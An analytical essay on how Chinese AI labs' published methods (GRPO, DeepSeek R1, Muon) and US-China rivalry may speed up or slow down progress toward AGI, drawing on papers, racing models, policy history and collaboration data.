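DeepSeek's best-known claim is that it trained V3 for $5.576 million. The company calculated this figure by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours of the official training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and, because it is based on a rental price, the cost of buying the 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

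The excluded research could easily have cost more than the final run. If the final run used about 10% of DeepSeek's research compute, the share estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the whole project's compute would have cost about $56 million at the same rental price.

DeepSeek later said that turning its base model, V3, into the reasoning model R1 cost $294,000. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, this was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. The article's subheading gives R1's cost as $300,000, which leaves out the base model.

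These figures are still low. Scientific American reports that rival models are thought to have cost tens of millions of dollars. But these figures should be compared with the cost of other companies' final training runs, not with an American company's annual budget.

### GRPO and the R1 recipe

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model after its first stage of training. The model tries a task, receives a reward if it does well, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. The usual method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn.

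Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a version that does without this second model. They called it Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the training software compares each answer's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model gives four answers and only one is correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so the model shifts towards the correct one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

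The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO reduces the number of model copies in memory from three to two. But with GRPO, developers often have to generate far more answers to each question. In Shao and colleagues' tests, training with GRPO raised a small model's score on competition mathematics from 46.8% to 51.7%.

DeepSeek then used GRPO on a much larger scale, as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes. The company started from the V3 base model and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, without showing it how a person would reason. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches.

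The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek made R1 by adding thousands of examples written in a conversational style and further rounds of training. It released both models, along with smaller ones it had trained on R1's outputs.

The recipe is public and fairly simple, but GRPO itself may not be essential to it. The researchers report in the supplement to their paper that PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but did nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage is therefore mostly that it needs less computing and is easier to use.

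If R1's training recipe relied on copying American models, it would be useless to a company already at the frontier. DeepSeek told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, although the base model's web data contained many answers from them. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure of this, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested the recipe probably works well enough without copying.

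### Moonshot and the Muon optimiser

An optimiser is the rule for changing a model's parameters after each training step. Most developers of large models have used one called AdamW. In 2024 Jordan and colleagues proposed an alternative, Muon, which did well on small language models.

AdamW adjusts each number separately, while Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters at once. Any proposed change M to a matrix can be written as:

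M = UΣVᵀ

U and V give the directions of the change, and Σ gives its strength in each direction. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which makes the change equally strong in every direction. This prevents a few directions from dominating the learning. Calculating UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, tested Muon at Moonshot. They found that its advantage shrank with larger models and longer training because some parameters kept growing. They solved this by adding weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, and by scaling the updates to each matrix according to its shape. In their tests, Muon then matched AdamW with about 52% of the training compute. Moonshot used Muon to train a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens, and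 released the model and the code.

Other researchers have found similar savings on small models. *Muon* (2025) reports that the method needed 48–52% of AdamW's compute in models with compressed attention and sparse experts. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that models with one to four billion parameters needed about two billion more tokens to reach the same error with AdamW than with Muon.

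The evidence for larger models is encouraging but less clear. *Dion* warns that Moonshot's software repeats some calculations on several chips, which could require a lot of extra compute for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. When Nvidia later trained Moonshot's Kimi K2 with its own software, each chip did about 2% less useful work per second with Muon than with AdamW, a small loss if Muon really halves the compute needed. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, including one of Nvidia's Nemotron designs, and found that Muon matched or beat AdamW. That is a weaker result than halving the compute, though Muon's advantage grew when the models processed more text at each step.

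### How much a method like Muon could be worth

With effective compute growing 12- to 15-fold a year, a method that cuts the compute needed to 52% is worth about three months of progress:

ln(1/0.52) / ln(12) = 0.26 years

A developer would gain this much if it applied the saving to all its training and had nothing as good already. Muon would save less than that, because this evidence comes from pretraining, and training now also includes a lot of reinforcement learning.

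China's contribution also accounts for only part of the gain. Jordan and colleagues invented Muon, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that others working on Muon added weight decay at about the same time. If someone else would have made Muon work for large models six months later, the leading company would benefit from the Chinese work for those six months. After that, it would keep little of the gain beyond what it had learned or built with the better models.

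An invented example shows how quickly these conditions reduce the effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the leading company had nothing as good, and a 10% chance that nobody else would have made Muon work at large scale before AGI arrived. The expected gain from Moonshot's work is then:

3 months × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 months

One contribution of this size would bring AGI forward by four or five days, and a dozen would bring it forward by nearly two months. Such contributions are one way extra research effort speeds up progress, so this gain shouldn't be added to the earlier estimate of one to three months.

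### Who has adopted the methods

Muon's clearest adopters are other Chinese companies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. Moonshot's variant for Kimi K2 limits some values in the attention calculation to prevent sudden failures in training. Chinese laboratories evidently learn from each other quickly, which could shorten their lag even if no American company uses their work.

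Some American developers have adopted these methods too. Nvidia has built Muon into Megatron, its software for training large models, so any developer that uses Megatron can try Muon with little extra work. Meta used GRPO to train SWE-RL, a system for repairing software. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), SWE-RL solved 41.0% of the problems in a well-known set of programming tasks, the best result for a medium-sized model at the time.

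Similar designs are weaker evidence of Chinese influence. *LIMINAL* (2025) describes sparse experts in both DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4, but Meta could have taken the idea from the earlier research that DeepSeek used. Ideas also move in both directions between Chinese and other developers. DeepSeek based its method for predicting several tokens at once on work by Gloeckle and colleagues, and one of the models in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* has similar layers.

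None of these examples shows OpenAI, Anthropic or Google using a Chinese method in its best models. Those three companies are the most likely to reach AGI first, so their choices have the most effect on when AGI arrives.

### What American companies may already have known

The main objection to counting these methods as a gain is that the leading American companies may have already developed equivalents in private. They have more chips for experiments and publish little about how they build their models, so they could have known about a method for several months before it became public.

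The objection is strongest for R1, because OpenAI had already released a reasoning model, o1. OpenAI hadn't published its method, so DeepSeek's paper was very useful to others who wanted to build such a model. At least Google probably knew most of what it needed about sparse experts, given its earlier work on them.

It is harder to say whether other developers would have found the savings from MLA and Muon without the Chinese laboratories. The chip shortage may have led those laboratories to savings that richer companies had neglected. But American companies also spend heavily on running models, so they had good reason to look for the same savings.

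Outsiders can check much of what the Chinese laboratories claim by measuring a released model's memory use, repeating the training comparisons on a small scale and looking up when a paper came out. They can't inspect the design of Claude, GPT or Gemini, or find out when their developers first tried a particular method. A model's price and speed give hints, but a low price could also come from a smaller model, better chips or a willingness to lose money. Company statements wouldn't settle the question either, because American companies have a commercial reason to say they learned nothing from a rival, and Chinese companies have a reason to stress their originality.

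The leader probably already knows a substantial part of what Chinese laboratories publish. That part adds nothing at the frontier, so it reduces the gain just as work that never reaches the leader does.

### Research and products built on open models

Chinese laboratories may also advance frontier research indirectly, by giving other researchers good models to work with. Researchers can examine an open-weight model's internal calculations, change its parameters and test new training methods on it, whereas someone who rents access to a closed model can usually see only its answers. A university group that could not afford to train DeepSeek-V3 can start from the finished model.

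Chinese open models are widely used. *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* (Thorbecke) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models account for more than half of all open-model downloads worldwide, and that researchers build on them more than on any others. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Qwen had passed one billion downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026, and that developers had built 113,000 variations. R1 had about 10.9 million downloads by September 2025.

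Download counts are higher than the number of users, because one person or automated system can download the same model many times. Modified versions of the models are better evidence that people are building on them, although many may be minor adjustments that nobody else uses.

Start-ups also use the models. In March 2026 the American company Cursor, which makes programming tools, disclosed that it had partly built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thorbecke also reports an estimate by a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that, among companies that pitch to the firm and use open-source AI, about 80% use Chinese models. Jordamøn repeats this as 80% of all American start-ups, a much bigger claim. If only a quarter of the companies that pitch to the firm used open models, the original estimate would mean that 20% of all those pitching used Chinese ones.

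Cursor's use of Kimi shows that the model is good enough to sell, but a company could serve millions of customers without discovering anything that helps OpenAI. What researchers learn from Chinese models is more relevant to AGI timelines. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the research on reinforcement learning in language models published in 2025 up to that September. This is one researcher's impression, and some of that research could owe very little to R1. Tunstall gave the more specific example of researchers extending R1's methods to subjects beyond mathematics and programming.

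Open models trail the frontier by several months, which limits their value for some kinds of research. Nobody can use them to study an ability that only the newest closed models have, but an older model may be good enough for testing a new optimiser or a new way to reward answers. Muon started with small models. Its original version lost much of its advantage at larger scale until developers corrected it, so a promising result from a university may still need expensive testing before it is useful at the frontier.

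Without Chinese models such as Qwen, researchers would have used other open models, such as Meta's Llama or those of the French company Mistral. The Chinese contribution is how much more researchers can do with Qwen than they could have done with the next best option. That difference has probably grown. Llama was once the main American alternative, but Meta released its Muse Spark model without open weights in April 2026, according to City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026).

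### Whether Chinese companies will keep publishing

In spring 2026, Chinese companies seemed to be becoming more secretive too. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reports that Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its cloud service, and that Zhipu kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. Jordamøn traces the change at Alibaba to September 2025, when the company first released a major model without its weights. Alibaba said it would keep offering open models in "developer-friendly sizes" while charging for its best models.

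The companies needed money. By ChinaTalk's count, investors from the Gulf states had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese government praises open source but has provided little money for it, and ChinaTalk didn't expect the government to start paying the billions that free releases would require.

However, several large open models came out over the summer. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.2, and in July Moonshot released those of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, a new design that Moonshot developed to make such a large model cheaper to run. City News Service reports no measured saving, so it is harder to judge what other developers could gain from this design than from Muon.

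Alibaba also changed course, saying on 3 August that it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model, the following week. Zhang (2026) reports in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that MiniMax was also planning an open release. In September, Jing (2026) found in *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* that Chinese companies were pressing ahead with open tools while American executives talked about slowing down. It was still unclear who would make money as more people used the Chinese models, a question raised in ИноСМИ's *Дар всему человечеству* (2026), a Russian version of a South China Morning Post article from October.

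Openness helps a company that is behind commercially. It attracts attention and staff, and makes it harder for American companies to charge for models that are only slightly better. A company in the lead would have more to lose by helping its competitors, so Chinese laboratories might stop publishing just when they had found something the American leaders most needed.

They could also publish less without closing their models completely. Releasing a model reveals its design, which users need to run it, but not its training data or all the methods that produced it. DeepSeek, for instance, didn't publish R1's training data. A laboratory could continue to help universities and start-ups by releasing weights while keeping its best training methods to itself.

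Secrecy would probably delay the spread of a method more often than prevent it, as happened with o1.

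## How Chinese competition changes American spending and policy

American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so even a small change in their effort could shift the date of AGI more than anything Chinese laboratories contribute directly. Economists have studied this kind of race since the 1970s, and they find that whether a rival makes companies try harder depends on how the competitors pay for their research and how close the race is.

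### Why a rival can raise or lower spending

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several identical firms competing to make the same discovery, with the whole prize going to the first to succeed. Each firm pays for its research at the start, and spending more raises its chance of success in any given year. When another firm joins, every firm is less likely to win, so each spends less. The discovery still comes sooner on average, because the extra firm adds more than the others cut.

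In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption by having firms pay for research as they go and stop when any firm succeeds. A rival's success then ends a firm's costs as well as its chance of winning, so heavy spending is less risky. A firm with no rivals can also work slowly because nobody else can win the prize first, so it spends more once it has rivals.

The table shows how much each firm changes its spending when another joins, using a hypothetical example. In this example, a firm's yearly chance of success grows with the square root of its spending, firms discount future profits at 10% a year, and a firm working alone would need ten years on average to succeed.

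| Change | Firms pay at the start (Loury) | Firms pay as they go (Lee and Wilde) |
|---|---|---|
| A second firm joins one | 12% less | 39% more |
| A fourth firm joins three | 16% less | 8% more |

AI developers have both upfront and ongoing costs. They have to finance a data centre long before they use it, but they can stop paying salaries and chip rent at short notice. They can also use the data centre to serve customers if somebody else reaches AGI first. Lee and Wilde's model is therefore probably closer to their situation, and in that model a fourth competitor makes much less difference than a second. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have been competing with each other even if China had stayed out. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert's survey of the wider research, finds that theory gives no single answer on how competition affects innovation.

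### Why the gap matters

In both of these models, no firm is ever ahead, because past work doesn't bring a firm closer to the discovery. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models a race in which firms progress toward a finish line and luck plays no part. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, because a firm that is clearly behind cannot win and has little reason to try, so the leader doesn't need to respond to it.

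When a model of a race includes luck, the follower always has some chance of winning. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found much the same in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their work if the follower catches up.

Laboratory experiments give these predictions mixed support. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired people at random and had them choose no, low or high research effort in each round until one of them reached a target. Tied players made the most effort, leaders made less, and followers made the least. When both players invested, each also gained a little knowledge from the other, and players invested more in the round after such a gain. But in *Racing with uncertainty*,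 an earlier experiment that tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not have the predicted effect. Neither experiment is a strong guide to how companies that spend billions behave.

If the theory is right, American companies should respond mainly to each other. Chinese models trail the frontier by about seven months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score in Epoch AI's data for only 47 days before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it in June 2026. A Chinese laboratory that caught up would presumably provoke a much stronger reaction than one that stayed half a year behind.

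### Trading safety for speed

Companies can also speed up without spending more, by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster. The teams' enmity towards each other, e, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

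If nobody knows how capable any team is, every team chooses:

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If μ and e are both 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the risk of disaster 50%. A third team would raise the risk to 67%. If e were 0.5 instead, two teams would take no risk. China's entry could raise n by adding teams, and it could raise e because many Americans would mind a Chinese victory more than a victory by another American company.

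When the teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so it takes more risks if the second team is close behind. But extra teams make a disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner will probably be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

This model includes no dates, and it implies an earlier AGI only if safety work takes time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety. That is plausible, but the effect on timelines depends on which precautions a company drops. Testing a finished system for less time before release gets it to customers sooner, but the system already exists. Dropping safety work that delays the next training run has a larger effect. If each generation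 takes six months, including one month of such delay, a company that eliminated the delay could finish three years of work in two and a half, as long as it didn't then have to wait for chips.

The effect of competition depends on how much the competitors think they would lose by coming second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that everyone shares the risk of catastrophe. Given these assumptions, under some conditions firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) attributes such races to the "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first country or company with sufficiently advanced AI could overpower all the others.

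Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, show why this belief leads to racing. In their example, two countries each get 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country is better off racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this misrepresents the choice, because racing makes catastrophe more likely for the winner too and the first country with AGI might not be able to dominate the rest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds that the leading country may be able to pause because it is ahead, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners.

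### The reaction to DeepSeek R1

The best-known test of how Americans react to Chinese competition began on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1. A week later, American technology shares lost $1 trillion in value in a single day. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary by Huw Roberts for the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the panic to investors realising that good models might need less computing power than they had thought and that American companies faced stronger competition. Both were reasons to put less money into American AI.

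Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on the day of the crash that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is the most direct evidence that a leading company meant to move faster because of China, but it is hard to find a release that clearly came early. OpenAI launched o3-mini four days later, but it had already said in December that it planned to do so around the end of January. Releasing a finished model sooner also does little to bring AGI forward.

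American companies announced large spending plans in the same few weeks.

| Announced by | Date in 2025 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3 January | About $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June |
| OpenAI and partners (Stargate) | 21 January | $500 billion over four years |
| Meta | 24 January | $60–65 billion of capital spending in 2025 |
| Alphabet | 4 February | About $75 billion of capital spending in 2025 |
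| Amazon | 6 February | About $100 billion of capital spending in 2025 |

Microsoft announced its spending plan before R1 came out. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate the day after R1's release, too soon for them to have arranged a project of that size in response. Meta also announced its plan before share prices fell. Alphabet and Amazon could have added some spending in response to DeepSeek, but most of their spending was probably already settled, because companies have to arrange land, power and chips long in advance. R1 clearly did not lead these companies to cut spending, but it is much less clear whether it led them to spend more.

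### Whether the frontier sped up afterwards

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use step-by-step reasoning. The faster trend began with OpenAI's first reasoning models, four months before R1. If R1 had spurred American laboratories to work much faster, their models should have started to improve faster after January 2025. R1 scored 139.7, while OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier, scored 142.7.

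The best score did not rise faster in the months after R1 either. It rose about 11.5 points a year between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, then about 15 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The difference may well be noise, since Epoch's 90% range for Claude Fable 5's score alone is more than six points wide. If the increase is real, it could be a delayed reaction to DeepSeek, because new data centres and training runs take time.

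This is good evidence that R1 did not cause the increase from 6 to 14 points a year, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. If R1 had sped up American progress by 10% from the day of its release, the best score in June 2026 would have been only about two points higher, too little to notice in these data.

Chinese competition before R1 is unlikely to explain the faster trend. American companies could have been reacting to it, but in spring 2024 the best Chinese models were still more than a year behind.

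### China as an argument in Washington

American companies were using China to win political support long before they had a strong Chinese competitor. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. That year, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that he was using the claim as a sales pitch. A 2020 survey of AGI projects found no large government programme in any country.

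The argument later became a standard reply to proposals for regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese companies. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The website claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies they thought would help China.

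OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It used the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. The following January, it wrote that another "seismic shock" from China was possible, according to The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China*. The warning may be sincere, but it also helps OpenAI argue for policies it wants.

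The Trump administration published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" in July 2025. Its measures include removing regulations, approving AI infrastructure faster, discouraging states from passing their own AI laws, and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. OpenAI and others had asked for much of this.

It is harder to show that fear of China caused these decisions. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to do so, but the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform the previous summer. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but he mainly objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were.

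The same fear has led to different policies. Under President Biden, officials who worried that China might reach AGI first mostly tried to slow China down with export controls, and they required American developers to report safety test results. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near and want to win by selling American technology around the world, which could send abroad advanced chips that American laboratories might have used.

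### Rivalry between American companies

Transformer's article draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, and others. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race with China for decisive power a "dangerous fiction". China's main AI programme does not mention AGI. On this view, the American companies are racing each other and would work just as fast without China.

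American companies built all thirteen reasoning models that had set a new best score in Epoch's data by June 2026, with ten from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. When Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Altman reportedly declared a "code red" inside OpenAI and put other projects on hold to improve ChatGPT, a reaction at least as strong as the one to DeepSeek. OpenAI regained the lead 23 days after Google's release.

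Chinese competition gives American AI companies an argument for government help that competition with each other doesn't. OpenAI can ask Congress to change copyright law because China might otherwise win, but it could hardly make the same argument about Google. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Fear of China may therefore help the companies get electricity, building permits and public money, even if it adds little to their own motivation.

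How much Chinese competition has changed American policy depends on what politicians would have done anyway. The Trump administration favours deregulation in most industries, so it would probably have removed some of the rules and approved some of the data centres without it. Competition with China has probably had a larger effect on military spending on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI warned about Chinese progress. However, not much of that money pays for frontier research.

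### What a stronger American effort would be worth

A lasting increase in American effort goes directly to the companies most likely to build AGI first. The gain from it has the same upper limit as the gain from extra Chinese effort, which the table shows for a world in which effort triples every year.

| Increase in American effort | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 month |
| 25% | 2.4 months |
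| 50% | 4.4 months |

A 50% increase in American spending because of China is hard to believe, since so many of the plans came before the R1 crash. An increase of about 10% seems possible, mostly through politics.

Political help would save more time if it removed an obstacle that was about to slow everyone down. For example, if an electricity shortage would otherwise cut the growth of effort from threefold to twofold a year, the growth expected in one year would take 19 months, so avoiding the shortage would save seven months. If fear of China made the necessary permits ten percentage points more likely, it would save about three weeks on average.

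### Cheap models and American revenue

Chinese competition could also slow frontier AI development by reducing the income that helps fund it. American companies partly finance new models by selling access to existing ones. If customers can get a Chinese model that is nearly as good for a fraction of the price, American companies have to lower their prices or lose sales. Roberts thought DeepSeek might lead investors to doubt the value of ever larger models and prefer cheaper ones that businesses could use right away.

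Lower profits do not always reduce a company's incentive to innovate, which Gilbert defines as the difference between what the company earns if it invests in research and what it earns if it doesn't. Suppose an American company makes $6 billion a year from its current model and would make $10 billion from a better one. Building the better model is worth an extra $4 billion a year. Then a Chinese company gives away a model as good as the American company's current one. Profits from the current model fall to $1 billion, but the better model would still earn $7 billion because nobody else has anything like it. Building it is now worth an extra $6 billion a year.

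The company has more reason to build the new model but $5 billion a year less to spend on it. It will probably speed up if investors cover the difference, but it may have to slow down if they don't.

The result also depends on how quickly Chinese companies catch up. If they matched the better model within weeks, it might earn only $2 billion, and building it would add $1 billion a year. With the current lag, an American company can charge high prices for a new model for some time. A much shorter lag could make the most expensive training runs unprofitable, although a company that expected AGI to be worth trillions might pay for them anyway.

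Investors have so far kept funding AI, and American spending on it has grown a great deal since R1 came out, though it might have grown faster without cheap Chinese models. If those models reduced American effort by a lasting 10%, they would delay AGI by a little over a month, about as much as a 10% increase would bring it forward.

### Sputnik, Apollo and the German bomb

Commentators often compare R1 with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Sputnik alarmed Americans, and the US government founded NASA the following year. In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in orbit, President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing by the end of the decade. NASA's share of federal spending rose from under 1% in 1961 to more than 4% in 1966, and two Americans landed on the Moon in 1969.

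Rivalry with the Soviet Union almost certainly brought the Moon landing forward by years. But Apollo had no commercial purpose, and the government might never have paid for it without that rivalry. American companies were already spending enormous sums on AI before R1. The Soviet Union had also done something America had not, whereas R1 was slightly weaker than an American model already on sale. According to RUSI's commentary, a real Sputnik moment would require China to move ahead, either by using AI much better across its economy or by succeeding with a different kind of advanced AI. The second would be more likely to change American research on AGI.

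The wartime atomic bomb shows that a rival can speed up a project even when the rival is not close to success. American and British scientists feared from 1939 that Germany would build a bomb first, and that fear was a main reason for the Manhattan Project. But by 1942 German officials had decided not to attempt a crash programme. In late 1944 Allied investigators found proof of how far behind Germany was, but the project continued and tested a bomb the following July. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because the original reason for the project no longer applied.

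Americans today can judge China's progress much better than the Allies could judge Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb, because Chinese companies release their models and anyone can test them. Americans know less about what the Chinese government intends to do, and that is what they are most likely to overestimate. American companies also have commercial reasons to build AGI, so better information about China might not slow them down much.

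## How rivalry can divide and slow AI research

Competition with China can also deprive researchers of co-authors, published methods, foreign colleagues and, in a war, chips. Many of these losses fall mainly on China and have little effect on when AGI first arrives. If restrictions lengthened the average Chinese lag from about seven months to nine, AGI would come only about five days later by the earlier bell-curve estimate, because China was unlikely to get there first anyway. Rivalry would delay AGI by much only if it slowed the leading American companies.

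### Joint research

Researchers in China and the United States co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in the ten years to early 2025, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). But growth in this collaboration has slowed. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford figures showing that joint papers rose about fourfold from 2010 to 2021, but by only 2.1% in the final year. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who studied 1.4 million AI papers, call the years since 2022 a period of "strategic bifurcation". Their study found that the Chinese-American partnership peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The Australian think tank ASPI gives the same peak year for critical technologies in general in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*,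 though the United States was still China's largest research partner.

Simple counts can mislead, because two countries that publish a lot will write many papers together even if they have no special interest in each other. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, compared the actual number of joint papers with the number to expect if countries chose their partners at random:

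z = (actual number − expected number) / standard deviation

The number of papers coauthored by researchers in China and the United States grew between 2000 and 2021 but fell further below the expected number over time. The same happened with citations between the two countries. This gap began to widen long before China became a large investor in general-purpose AI, so competition over AGI cannot have caused all of it.

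Some of the apparent decoupling also comes from the growth of Chinese science. If Chinese researchers go from writing 100 papers a year, 25 of them with foreigners, to 200, 40 of them with foreigners, the international share falls from 25% to 20% even though they are collaborating more. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that this share fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields it examined. It fell by 17.3 percentage points in psychology but only 2.7 in engineering. If security policy were the main cause, one would expect the opposite pattern.

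*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of American co-authors on Chinese papers fell sharply from 2018, while the European share kept rising. Growth in China's domestic research should have reduced both shares. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that often investigated scientists for failing to disclose Chinese affiliations. In a 2021 survey cited in the paper, 16% of scientists at top American universities who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early.

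### What the lost collaboration costs

To estimate the harm to Chinese science, Aghion and colleagues compared Chinese researchers who had often worked with Americans but never with Europeans to those who had often worked with Europeans but never with Americans. Relative to the second group, the first group's citations fell by 13% after 2018, and its papers in top journals fell by about 12%. The declines were largest among the most productive researchers.

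Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found no measurable fall in the number of papers by researchers in China who had relied heavily on American work. This is compatible with the result from Aghion and colleagues, who found only a small fall in the number of papers and mostly a loss of attention to them. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, though, since an American co-author also makes a paper better known in America.

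American science suffered too. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, found that American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with other foreigners. The National Institutes of Health had investigated life scientists' links with China. Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* reports that in the fields most affected by those investigations, the United States and China both published less in 2019 and 2020 than the rest of the world. Some research therefore seems to have been lost altogether.

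None of these studies is specifically about AI. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* finds that joint Chinese-American AI papers have more impact than others, but this may be because well-known, well-funded researchers are more likely to work with foreigners. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably had few joint projects with Chinese laboratories to lose. The loss of collaboration affects them mainly through universities, which train their staff and do some of the early research.

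Scientists can also learn from the other country's research without writing joint papers. Flynn and colleagues found that American scientists cited Chinese research as often as before, while Chinese papers' references to recent American work fell by 10–12%. If AI follows the same pattern, the United States, which has the leading developers, is still learning from China.

### Visas, travel and conferences

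Restrictions on people could affect American laboratories more directly, because those laboratories employ many researchers from China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that in studies of top AI papers, authors originally from China contributed at least as much to American output as authors from the United States.

Flynn and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 15% less likely to choose an American PhD programme and more likely to go to other English-speaking countries. The output of ethnically Chinese scientists already in America fell by 2–6% relative to that of similar colleagues.

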